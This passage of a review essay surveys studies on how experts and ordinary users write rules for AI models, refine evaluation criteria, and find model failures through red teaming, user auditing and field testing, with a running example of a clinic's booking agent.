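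The researchers could then wait a week and have everyone apply their criteria to answers from another model. A discovered criterion should still seem important to people and help them find faults in the new answers. People would probably drop an adapted criterion, or find that it never applied. The researchers could also show each group the other's list. If the paragraph readers gladly adopted the request for bullets, it would be a useful requirement even though it came from seeing a particular answer.

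*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) scores such lists by turning experts' comments on pieces of writing into criteria and comparing them with a reference list in six fields. Recall is how many of the important reference criteria the new list covers, and precision is how well it avoids excessive or inappropriate ones. Discovery should raise recall, while adaptation should lower precision. After refinement, recall rose in five fields and fell in none, and precision fell slightly on average. That looks like mostly discovery with a little adaptation, but software wrote these lists, and people may do better or worse.

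Any such test also has to allow for inconsistency in people's ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points was weak evidence that someone had changed their mind. The weight people gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed fairly stable. Szymanski and colleagues had no repeated item of this kind, so some of the changes they recorded may be noise.

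### Standards that rise over months

People's standards can also change between sessions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose one answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers kept only votes on models whose versions stayed fixed.

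For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions and changes to the website did not explain the rise. A change in who was voting did not explain it either, because votes from the same network address became harsher over time. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

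People did not change their minds about which model was better. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Visitors who had just seen a strong model also judged the next pair no more harshly, which is evidence against standards rising quickly, at least in their overall verdicts. Standards could still rise over months as people get used to better AI.

Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters demand more of the same answer or have learned to spot its flaws. Only the first is clearly a change in standards, since voters who spot more flaws may be applying their old standard better. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI, rate the same saved answers, and rate them again after a delay.

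The clinic's receptionist may therefore reject replies in August that she accepted in January, even if the agent has not changed. The manager could save a few conversations from the first session and have the receptionist judge them again alongside new ones. If she judges the old conversations more harshly than before, her standards have probably changed. Asking her which of two replies is better should get more consistent answers than asking whether one is good enough.

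*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes people using Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from a set of texts, and reports that their early spot checks shaped all their later refinements. Participants looked at examples from across the range of scores and removed criteria that were too specific or overlapped with others. A receptionist who starts with a mix of good and bad conversations and prunes her criteria at the end may avoid some of the narrowness that Ashktorab and colleagues saw.

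Szymanski and colleagues recommend getting experts' criteria before showing them any output, much as teachers are advised to write a marking scheme before reading pupils' work. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often revise the scheme as they mark and find common errors. The clinic's receptionist can do both by writing down her rules before she sees any output and labelling the ones she adds later. The manager can then test the later rules on a different set of conversations before making them permanent.

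## Do people write better rules when they can test the model as they write?

The receptionist's rules eventually become instructions to a model, and a sensible instruction can still produce a bad answer. For example, telling a booking agent to be brief might make it leave out the appointment time. Someone who writes rules without running the model has to guess at such effects.

In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) studied professionals writing rules for a model's behaviour, first without a model to test them on and later with one. The paper calls a set of these rules a policy. Well-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

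### Mental health experts write rules for OpenAI

Over 15 weeks from January to April 2024, OpenAI and outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine American mental health experts. Eight of the experts had doctorates in clinical psychology and one had a master's degree. The experts sorted examples of what people ask chatbots about their mental health, then drafted rules for the answers and voted on them.

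The experts had no model that followed their rules. They discussed playing down a client's feelings, which can help in therapy. One expert thought a model would struggle with this, so the group wrote a rule against it. Nobody could see whether the rule worked, or whether it would also make a model treat minor worries as crises. Another expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

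The experts had internet access throughout and could have tried their rules on a public chatbot. The researchers never saw anyone do so, perhaps because the experts were busy with the workshop tasks or did not know how to give a chatbot standing instructions. People may need someone to give them a working model to try, even when they could easily find one themselves.

Reading sample conversations still gave the experts plenty of specific ideas. When a user mentioned dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe they were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. A second suggested asking people to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten. A third wanted the model to find out what someone could afford before referring them to a therapist. The experts found these requirements without testing any rules, but the workshops had no comparison group to show how many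 more they would have found with testing.

### How PolicyPad works

In the last three workshops, the researchers showed the experts early versions of a tool for writing rules. The first was a shared document next to a chatbot that followed the document's rules. The experts liked writing a rule and seeing the chatbot's answer change, but they wanted a better way to work with the sample conversations, which the researchers call scenarios. The finished tool, PolicyPad, shows the rules and scenarios side by side.

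Suppose three lawyers are using it to write rules for legal questions. They open a scenario in which a tenant asks about an eviction and the model explains the law without asking where the tenant lives. In the document, one lawyer adds a rule that the model must ask for the jurisdiction first. She then regenerates the answer, so the model replies to the same message again with the new rule in its instructions.

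If the model now asks where the tenant lives, she can continue the conversation as a tenant who would rather not say. The model might then refuse to help at all, even though the tenant has to be out by Friday. The lawyers would revise the rule to allow for urgent cases and regenerate the answer again.

In PolicyPad, each person tests the model in a private panel and can bring a conversation into the shared document for the others to see. When the group saves its rules, PolicyPad regenerates the latest answer in every scenario, so the group can see if a rule written for one conversation has made the answer in another worse.

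PolicyPad also provides help that has little to do with testing. It shows a short list of standards for good rules, which the researchers call heuristics, above the document. The group can rewrite an answer to their liking, and a language model then suggests a rule that would produce something similar.

### Therapists and lawyers try it

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had also attended the OpenAI workshops. Each group wrote one set of rules about the model's tone and another about guardrails, the firm limits that keep it safe and legal. They used PolicyPad for one set and a simpler tool for the other, and the order varied between groups.

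| | PolicyPad | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Live model that follows the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Scenarios | Five, inside the tool | Opening messages only, in a separate file on request |
| Heuristics | Yes | No |
| Suggested rules | Yes | No |
| Demonstration | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time for writing rules | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Novel rules | 40 | 10 |
| Novel rules as a share of all rules | 51.9% | 18.2% |

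A rule counted as novel if it added something beyond the Model Spec, Claude's constitution as published in 2023, and a list of principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. Judging by the percentages, the groups wrote about 77 rules with PolicyPad and 55 with the simpler tool. The whole increase was in novel rules, since the groups wrote fewer familiar ones with PolicyPad (about 37, compared with about 45).

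Many of the novel rules were about when the model should defer to a human. One mental health group let it offer empathy and reassurance, but wanted it to hand over to a therapist once someone seemed to need a particular treatment, such as exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A group of lawyers wanted it to defer to a human when users wanted to share confidential information, because legal privilege might apply. Another group told it to answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

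Other rules set out what the model should ask first. One legal group wanted it to ask for the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. Another wanted the date of the offence, the location and the person's current legal status, and told the model not to help without such details. A mental health group wanted it to ask how long a problem had lasted, how distressing it was and what the person had already tried. Some rules covered procedure, such as giving crisis hotline details with little other text.

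### What the comparison measured

The groups had the same live model in both conditions, so with either tool they could write a rule, see how it changed an answer and revise the rule. The gap between 40 and 10 is therefore not strong evidence for testing, and probably comes from the other things PolicyPad provided.

With the simpler tool, the groups got at most the opening messages of each scenario and had to produce the rest of the conversation themselves. That makes it harder to think of rules about when to hand over to a human, because those rules often depend on what the user says later. Participants also found it awkward to show each other what they had discovered, and one asked to share their screen.

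Another was the heuristics, one of which asked for rules that drew on real professional practice. This led three of the four mental health groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a technique for helping clients find their own reasons to change, and two to discuss when therapists must break confidentiality. One of those two then wrote a rule that the model should say early on that the conversation is not confidential and ask whether the user has any questions about that. An interviewer could have asked about professional practice without a model to test.

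The suggested rules are harder to assess, because participants accepted every one. One said the suggestions expressed what was hard to put into words, and another accepted imperfect ones because they prompted further ideas. A suggestion based on a therapist's own edit may well reflect what the therapist wants, but people might also accept a reasonable sentence because that is easier than writing their own. The same doubt applied to the rewritten requirements in Mircea and colleagues' study. The count of novel rules does not separate rules that began as suggestions from rules the experts wrote themselves.

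Participants also rarely challenged each other, perhaps out of politeness, so a rule could enter the document without anyone having to defend it.

A new study could measure the effect of testing by giving every group the same scenarios, heuristics and suggestions but letting only half the groups regenerate answers. The other half would read saved answers and write rules without seeing how their rules would change the answers.

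### A novel rule can still be a bad one

To check whether each rule was novel, GPT-4.1 compared it with the existing documents three times, using a different definition of novelty each time. Two members of the research team then reviewed the rules that GPT-4.1 had classified as novel all three times, first separately and then together. They still disagreed about two rules, which did not count as novel.

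Before their discussion, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. Kappa is the agreement between two people beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. If each annotator had called half the rules novel, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.41 would mean they agreed on about 70%.

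The annotators mostly disagreed about what "novel" meant. That makes the exact percentages unreliable, but it would not favour PolicyPad unless they knew which tool a rule came from. A bigger worry is that all the rules came from only eight groups, so one or two prolific groups could account for much of the gap.

Novelty also depends on the documents used for comparison. These included earlier work with lawyers but nothing similar for mental health, so a therapist's routine practice could count as novel just because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had written it down. Such a rule may be very useful to an AI company. But a rule can also be novel because other experts rejected the idea. The lawyers in the earlier workshops all agreed that AI should not recommend legal actions, while some lawyers in this study saw no problem with it.

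When groups rated the policies of another group in their field, they found little difference between the tools. Policies written with either tool typically scored 4 out of 5, both on whether they covered important considerations and on whether the raters agreed with them. The additional novel rules did not make the policies noticeably better to other professionals, though with so few raters and such high scores, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

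The raters only read the rules. A rule to withhold help until someone supplies a date, a place and a legal status may seem careful to a reader and still fail a person who has a hearing the next morning. A better test would run both sets of rules on new conversations and have experts compare the answers without knowing which rules produced them.

Feng and colleagues used Llama 3.3, partly because it had no policy trained into it beyond basic safeguards. A commercial model already trained to follow its maker's rules may respond differently to the same instruction, so experts would need to retest their rules on the model that will use them.

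### Writing rules from cases

If the scenarios account for much of PolicyPad's advantage, concrete cases should help even when there is no model to test. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with students in two university classes, who wrote rules about using generative AI in their coursework. A randomly chosen half of each class used a system for suggesting concrete cases, voting on whether to allow them and linking them to rules. The other half could write, edit and discuss rules but had no special support for cases.

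In the first class, 14 of the 19 rules written with case support (74%) won a clear majority in the final vote, compared with 7 of the 31 written without it (23%). In the second class, the figures were 8 of 11 (73%) and 7 of 19 (37%). But the students with case support in the second class wrote only one more popular rule than the others. Most of the difference in percentages there came from writing fewer rules that didn't win a clear majority.

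Even without the support, specific cases inspired 53% of students' new rules and edits, compared with 58% in the half who had it. The support mainly helped students use each other's cases, which inspired 32% of the changes with it and 19% without it. A receptionist testing an agent alone would miss this benefit, since she has only her own patients in mind.

Instructors and outside raters found the rules written with case support clearer and more nuanced, but also less concise and possibly too comprehensive for a course. As with PolicyPad, the fuller system included AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, so the cases may not explain all of the difference. A majority vote does not prove that a rule is good, although it matters more than novelty when the voters will have to follow the rules.

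The choice of test cases also matters. *Botender* (2025) describes a tool that lets communities on Discord, a chat platform, write instructions for their own bots. The tool looks for phrases that are ambiguous, are too narrow, or could unintentionally harm the community. It then writes messages that expose the problem and shows how the bot would reply.

In an online study, 90 people compared five of these provocative cases with five ordinary ones for the same instructions, without knowing which were which. Most said the provocative set revealed more to improve. When they rated individual cases on this, the provocative ones averaged 4.1 and the ordinary ones 3.5. One participant said the ordinary cases showed the bot "doing its job correctly". Participants judged the cases but did not rewrite the instructions, so the study cannot show that provocative cases lead to better rules.

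The researchers also had 31 people in six Discord communities use the tool for five days. The participants saved 800 cases and deployed 69 bot tasks, including one that answers angry messages in the style of a cowboy calming his horse. After each edit, the tool reran the saved cases to check that the change had not brought back an old fault. This matters because non-experts tend to focus on the current conversation and forget the ones they have already fixed.

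### Working prototypes and mock-ups

Like UTOPIA's cardboard printer, a mock-up of an AI product cannot show how the model fails. Subramonyam, Seifert and Adar, in *ProtoAI*, give the example of a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. The designer has to run the model on real photographs to learn that it fails when the owner is too far away or has their eyes closed.

*In Situ AI Prototyping* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared working prototypes with more conventional methods. The researchers built MobileMaker, a tool for making simple AI apps that run on a phone. Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried one app that turned a photo into a music playlist and another that turned a photo into ideas for videos.

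Each participant used one of the apps on a phone for 25 minutes, in and around the office, and could change the app by describing what they wanted. For the other app, they sat at a desk and clicked through a static mock-up. They then searched for images online and ran them through the app's prompt in an editor, where they could also edit the prompt. Both conditions included a live model, so the study does not show what people would have asked for with the mock-up alone.

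On the phone, participants photographed whatever was around them and came across odd inputs. One took a picture of a dog with "Brandy" written at the edge, and the first song on the playlist was "Brandy (You're a Fine Girl)". Another photographed a carton of milk, hoping for coffee-shop music, but got songs with milk-related titles. The app's instructions didn't specify whether the playlist should match the object or the mood.

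Participants could also compare the answers with what was happening around them. When the app described a relaxed game of pool as competitive, the person who took the photo knew it was wrong and realised that a single still image might not be enough to judge the mood. At the desk, people tended to look for typical images and got the results they expected. One participant searched for the singer John Legend, chose an album cover and got mostly songs from that album.

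Testing also led one participant to drop a bad request. They had asked for a full script with every video idea, but when they tried it, they found it far too much to read on a phone. They said that if they had been writing at a desk, they would probably have asked for scripts without noticing the problem. This benefit would not show up in any of the novelty counts, because dropping a request leaves the final document with one fewer requirement.

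The static mock-ups, however, prompted bolder ideas, such as building the video app into existing social media platforms and having it write captions. On the phone, people focused on changes that MobileMaker could make immediately and refined one version step by step, which Petridis and colleagues thought could cause tunnel vision. They suggest using mock-ups early, when the basic idea is still open, and working prototypes later.

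Participants rated the phone version as more enjoyable (6.12 out of 7 against 4.75) and more realistic (5.88 against 3.31). Their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on how easily they thought of feedback, how well they could communicate it or how easily designers could act on it. The researchers did not count the problems found in each condition, so the study is better evidence about the kinds of feedback people gave than about the amount.

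### Writing rules without testing them

The closest comparison between writing rules with and without testing them comes from keyword filters, which are much simpler than language models. For *ModSandbox*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2022) interviewed five volunteer Reddit moderators who wrote rules for AutoModerator, a program that can remove or comment on posts containing certain words. The moderators could not estimate what a rule would do before switching it on. Two submitted test posts from fake accounts.

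A later version of this work, *ModSandbox* (2023), describes an experiment with 20 moderators and 595 posts from a forum about careers in computing. The moderators wrote rules to catch posts asking how to get a computing job without a relevant degree and, in a separate task, posts related to Covid-19. Everyone wrote their first rules with a basic tool that let them browse and search the posts but did not show which ones a rule would catch. Ten then revised their rules in a sandbox that showed this, while the other ten used the basic tool again.

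The chance to revise their rules made little difference by itself. Six of the ten moderators who used the basic tool twice changed nothing in either task, saying they were already satisfied with their rules. Moderators who used the sandbox found a good deal to change. One of them revised a rule about computing jobs that would have caught 552 of the 595 posts, and the new version caught 108.

The moderators also agreed more about which posts to catch when they used the sandbox. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, rose from 0.037 to 0.156 in the first task and from 0.614 to 0.732 in the second. It fell in both tasks for the moderators who used the basic tool twice. But the researchers point out that people can agree because they have all made the same mistake.

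Evidence that the rules became more accurate is weaker. In the first task, the posts they caught became slightly more similar to the target examples, but the change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The second task showed no significant change. The researchers could not check the rules against a list of correct answers because the two people they hired to make one disagreed too often. The sandbox also pointed out likely mistakes and highlighted the words responsible, so even here some of the benefit may have come from this extra help rather than from testing the rules.

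The experiment shows that people can be satisfied with an untested rule and then change it substantially once they see its effects. It is hard to say how far this applies to language models. A keyword filter applies a careless rule literally, whereas a language model will often infer what the writer meant, so there may be fewer glaring mistakes to find. But a moderator can get a fair idea of what a keyword rule will catch by searching for the keyword, while the only way to find out how a model will follow an instruction to be supportive but brief is to run it.

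## Do ordinary users find failures that expert testers miss?

Running a model shows what an instruction does, but only for the messages somebody thinks to send. Professional testers know how models tend to break, but they have probably never heard of booking a double slot for a patient who needs an interpreter. A medical receptionist is familiar with her patients' needs, though she may never have tried to make a model fail.

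Professionals test systems by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In user auditing, the system's users look for the failures. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos, Eslami and Holstein studied an informal kind of user auditing, in which people notice something wrong with a product they already use and start testing it. Park, Barreto and colleagues, in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), summarise the claim from this research that everyday users uncover failures experts overlook, especially ones that appear only in particular contexts or when people use a system in ways the designers of a controlled test did not anticipate.

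In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's previews of large photos seemed to crop out Black faces and keep white ones. Users tested this by posting photos with a face at each end, and others repeated the test with new pairs of faces. Twitter replied that it had checked the algorithm for racial bias before launch and found none. In 2021, it invited the public to look for biases in the algorithm and offered a bounty. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe another case in *WeAudit*, in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and found that the pictures mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, looking sad, lonely and inactive.

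So users do sometimes find failures that developers missed. These cases can't show how often, because nobody writes up the users who looked and found nothing. Twitter also had millions of users looking at previews, so somebody was likely to spot a problem that a small team had missed. A clinic that has one receptionist try a model for half an hour is less likely to find such a problem.

### What 45 students found in an image generator

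Deng and colleagues built a website, WeAudit, to help users deliberately search for failures. A user explores prompts for an image generator, inspects the pictures, considers whether they could harm anyone, and reports the problem. Other people then discuss the report and verify it by saying whether they understand the harm. The website shows the pictures from two prompts side by side, offers 50 worked examples from experts' past audits, and lists the topics that other users have covered.

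Before building it, the researchers watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 test an image generator. Ten of them drew on their own lives only after the researchers told them to. This matters because personal experience is supposed to be users' advantage over experts.

In the main study, 45 students in two university classes spent 40 minutes looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text. They could then use the website's forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared two prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were much better quality. An expert could have made the same comparison but might never have thought of it.

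As a group, though, the students mostly focused on familiar topics. Of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Twelve students said that seeing what others had covered nudged them towards neglected topics, but the imbalance remained. Students who viewed more of the worked examples reported more problems per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), and many of those reports were close variations on the examples. One student viewed an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles and immediately submitted a report about professional and unprofessional headshots.

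Deng and colleagues conclude that the students found previously undetected biases. Their evidence is mostly that students noticed harms they themselves had overlooked at first, not harms that experts had missed. No experts audited the same model for comparison, and earlier expert audits had already found plenty of racial and gender bias in image generators.

Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living reviewed the reports, and all found them useful. They liked learning why someone considered a picture harmful and to whom. Several said that comments from other users expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first. However, the researchers and the people checking the reports found dozens of them hard to interpret.

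Reports are hard to check because a report of a failure that only some people can recognise may seem mistaken to everyone else. Deng and colleagues hired 84 crowd workers to say whether they understood why each reporter had found the pictures harmful, and on average about 80% did. In a few cases, all the researchers understood a report but most of the crowd workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in marginalised groups that had few members among the crowd workers. A majority vote could therefore discard the reports that make asking users worthwhile.

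### Thousands of people try to break chatbots

Public red-teaming events involve many more people. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Park and colleagues. The participants came from outside the companies, but people who attend a hacking conference are not typical users.

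*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates public red teaming, in which members of the public try to make a system fail, from field testing, in which people use it for ordinary purposes while researchers record what happens. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, and field testing can show how often it comes up in normal use.

The US standards agency NIST tried both kinds of tester in the pilot of its ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal that suits somebody's diet, and planning a trip.

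*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in breaking chatbots, held in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and software engineers, among others. They picked the testers for a follow-up event from the 30 top scorers. This was a sensible way to find good testers, but it meant that those testers were not a representative sample of the public.

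A third event, run with Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Involving the public makes sense here because a small expert team is unlikely to know nine languages and the stereotypes associated with them. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped run these events, say the approach works, but they don't report how many failures people found.

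In the pilot reported by NIST (2025), assessors read 508 conversations and judged whether the application had broken its rules, either by giving out prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. They found a violation in 49 (18%) of the 267 judgements that NIST labels calibrated. In the larger uncalibrated set of 964 judgements, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times. Since trained assessors with the full conversation sometimes couldn't tell whether the application had broken a rule, users who are busy planning a meal may not be able to either.

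These counts mix scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. For three of the applications, NIST also scores the three kinds of test separately:

| Score out of 10 (higher is worse) | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, scripted prompts | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Rule violations, red teamers | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Rule violations, ordinary users | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
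| Ordinary users' own ratings | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing scores across applications, but the scores within each column are informative. Red teamers, who were trying to expose violations, found more than ordinary users in all three applications. The scripted prompts exposed fewer violations than the red teamers in two applications but more in the meal planner. The meal planner script was only eight messages about a barbecue, but whoever wrote it had considered the guests' dietary needs and mentioned a vegetarian, a nut allergy and a guest with coeliac disease.

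Ordinary users rated the TV guide poorly for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, but did not complain about spoilers. NIST's questionnaire for red teamers had no question about whether the application was helpful, so this problem could easily have gone unrecorded without the field test. The lack of complaints about spoilers is weaker evidence, because users may not recognise a spoiler for an episode they haven't seen. These are example scores from a pilot, so small differences between them mean little.

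NIST designed the field tests to show what people come across in regular use, how often it does good or harm, and to whom. Developers need this information to decide which failures to fix first, and a contest to break the guardrails can't provide it, however many people enter.

### Twelve minutes with a shopping assistant

In February 2026, Park and colleagues had 71 students from one university course try to make a shopping assistant fail. Most of the students were new to red teaming. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 and recommended products in a few sentences. Each student tested it for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with help from AI. About half started alone, and the rest started with AI help.

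Students had three AI tools. One suggested messages to send, which the researchers call probes. Another flagged possible failures in the finished conversation, and a third drafted the report. Students could edit or ignore anything the tools produced.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
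| Students who found nothing | 62 | 39 |
| Probes rated High or Critical | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Without help, the class found one failure for about every 77 minutes of testing, and all 11 came from nine students. With help, 30 students had a higher success rate and six had a lower one. The other 35 found no failures in either condition.

The help also raised the average number of different strategies each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. But the class as a whole had already covered every strategy and every type of failure without help. This is a good argument for asking several people instead of giving one person a better tool, at least when the aim is variety.

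Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had. Six described being anchored by them, and one of these noticed that their own probes had begun to follow a similar style. People who tried early versions of WeAudit also stayed close to the examples they saw. Examples seem to help people who don't know where to start, but they make users less likely to bring up something the researchers hadn't thought of.

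### What counted as a success

The increase from 4.0% to 14.2% depends on how Park and colleagues decided that a probe had succeeded. They had GPT-5.2 extract each student's own verdict from the student's comments and final report, rather than having independent judges read the conversations. They instructed GPT-5.2 not to judge the conversation itself and to count ambiguous comments as successes.

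In the assisted condition, an AI usually wrote the report. Of 160 reports that began as AI drafts, students submitted 150 unchanged. GPT-5.2 was therefore often searching for students' opinions in text that another model had written. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping.

The flagging tool may also have changed what students thought. It flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 assisted probes, and in 96% of those cases the student put the problem in the same category as the tool did. Some students said the tool caught safety problems they would have missed, and others said it flagged harmless answers. Both are plausible, but the study can't show which happened more often.

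The assistant failed on 89% of the assisted probes according to the tool's flags, 43% according to students' High or Critical ratings, and 16.5% according to GPT-5.2's reading of the students' verdicts. These figures differ too much for any of them to be a reliable failure rate for the assistant.

The probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted condition and 4.4% of the time without help. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as some said they did. But in that condition they also had one tool that pointed out failures and another that wrote them up, which could raise the success rate even if their probes were no better. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

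The researchers also showed the results to four people who worked on responsible AI at or with one e-commerce platform. These practitioners disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most common type of failure, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy and fairness problems, which her team would escalate no matter how rare they were.

They agreed more about what information was missing. They wanted to know what the testers had covered, including failed attempts, and whether somebody could repeat a successful attempt after a fix. A clinic needs the same information, so the receptionist should save the whole conversation and the state of the calendar whenever the agent fails.

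### How many tries it takes

Even with perfect scoring, short sessions would miss many failures. Suppose each probe independently has probability *p* of revealing a failure. Then the probability that *n* probes all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Among the unaided students, *p* was 11 ÷ 248, or about 4.4%, and the average student sent 3.5 probes. The probability of finding nothing was therefore about 0.956 to the power of 3.5, or 85%, and 87% of the students found nothing. Luck alone would produce a similar result, so the students who found nothing were not necessarily worse testers than the others.

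The chance of at least one find reaches 95% when (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5%. At this success rate, that takes 67 probes, or about 20 students and four hours of their combined time. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 11 successes. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2.5% to 8%, which would mean between about 120 and 40 probes.

That is the number needed to find at least one failure of any kind. Finding a particular failure that only one probe in a hundred would reveal takes 299 probes for the same 95% chance. Real probes are also not independent, because people repeat their own ideas and copy the examples they have seen. As a result, 67 probes from one person will usually be less varied than 67 from twenty people.

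The same formula shows how little a session without failures proves. After *n* clean tries, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the rate *p* that would produce such a run 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3 ÷ *n*. If the receptionist sends 20 messages and nothing goes wrong, the agent could still fail on up to about 15% of such messages. She would need 300 clean tries to lower the limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

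The limit applies to patients' messages only if the ones she sends are a fair sample of what patients write. Similarly, the 4.4% in the shopping study is weak evidence of how often the assistant would fail an ordinary shopper, because the students were trying to cause trouble.

The receptionist can choose test messages from memory instead of picking them at random. Suppose one patient in 50 needs an interpreter. A random sample of 20 messages would have only a 33% chance of including one from such a patient, but she can include one on purpose because she remembers the patient. A professional red teamer also chooses deliberately, but relies on knowledge of how models fail. Either of them can find in five minutes what random testing might take days to find, and each will miss things that the other would try early. Users' different knowledge seems a better reason to involve them than any general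 talent for finding faults, which the shopping study gives little sign of.

### Users and experts on the same system

To find out whether users catch what experts miss, researchers would have to give both groups the same system. The studies of WeAudit and the shopping assistant had no expert group. NIST's pilot compared red teamers with ordinary users, but the two groups had different instructions as well as different backgrounds, so researchers can't use the scores to separate the effect of skill from the effect of trying to break the system.

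*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on testers' experience. Six employees of a large technology company each spent 30 minutes looking for failures with a tool that used a language model to suggest tests. Three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, and the other three tested a commercial program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

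People with more experience of AI found more failures when testing the bot, but not when testing the labelling program. Each group had only three people, so neither result is strong evidence. Even if experience made no difference, the number of failures found by three people would rise with their experience one time in six by chance. All six testers also worked in technology, so none was an ordinary user.

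They found far more failures than the students did, averaging about 20 each for the bot and 28 for the labelling program. They may have been better testers, but the systems were also much older and weaker, and the standard for failure was looser. For example, the bot failed a test by answering that the best band was probably Radiohead.

What participants tried depended partly on their own lives. One person had a child's mathematics textbook nearby and asked the bot simple sums, which it got wrong. Another asked for a restaurant in Seattle, as they might have asked a search engine, and participants noticed that the bot invented restaurants there. Neither question takes expertise, although a professional would probably have tried arithmetic too.

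Experts had also contributed to the tool. Rastogi and colleagues first watched six researchers, each with more than seven years' experience, look for failures, and turned their strategies into templates with blanks to fill in. About 37% of the failures the employees found came directly from these templates. One employee used a template to ask for news about female priests, a subject the employee had chosen, and found two failures. A clinic could do something similar by having a tester explain a few general ways agents fail, then asking the receptionist which of her patients each one would affect.

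In a direct comparison, receptionists and professional testers would spend the same time on the same version of the booking agent. Judges who didn't know which group had found each failure would merge the duplicates, and the failures would then be counted as found by receptionists only, by professionals only or by both. The overlap would help estimate how many failures both groups had missed. If each group found 20 failures and 16 were the same, there would probably be few left to find, but if only two were the same, there would probably be many more. The judges would also have to weigh each failure by how often it would affect a patient.

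### Red teaming for show

Some critics doubt that red teaming achieves much. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether it was a silver bullet or "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them safer. Kennedy and colleagues accept that it is no silver bullet, and repeat the complaints that companies' own testers know too much about the product, rely on the developers' categories of harm and have backgrounds that are too similar.

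Public events deal with those complaints fairly well, but they can be for show in another way, since a large turnout is good publicity even if nobody learns what the participants found. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day event held in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024 as a follow-up to the ARIA contest. About 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail, but the results reportedly went unpublished for political reasons.

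The companies whose systems were tested may still have learned from the exercise. For everyone else, the count of 139 failures is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it took to find them, how many would affect an ordinary user, and how many could still be reproduced after the companies tried to fix them.

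## What changes when the system acts instead of answering?

The shopping assistant that the students tested only recommended products, whereas an agent could place the order. The same difference explains the clinic's lost appointment, which happened only because the agent changed the calendar itself. If the receptionist had asked a chatbot how to move a patient from Tuesday to Thursday, she would have read its advice and made the change herself, and she would never have given up the Tuesday slot before booking Thursday.

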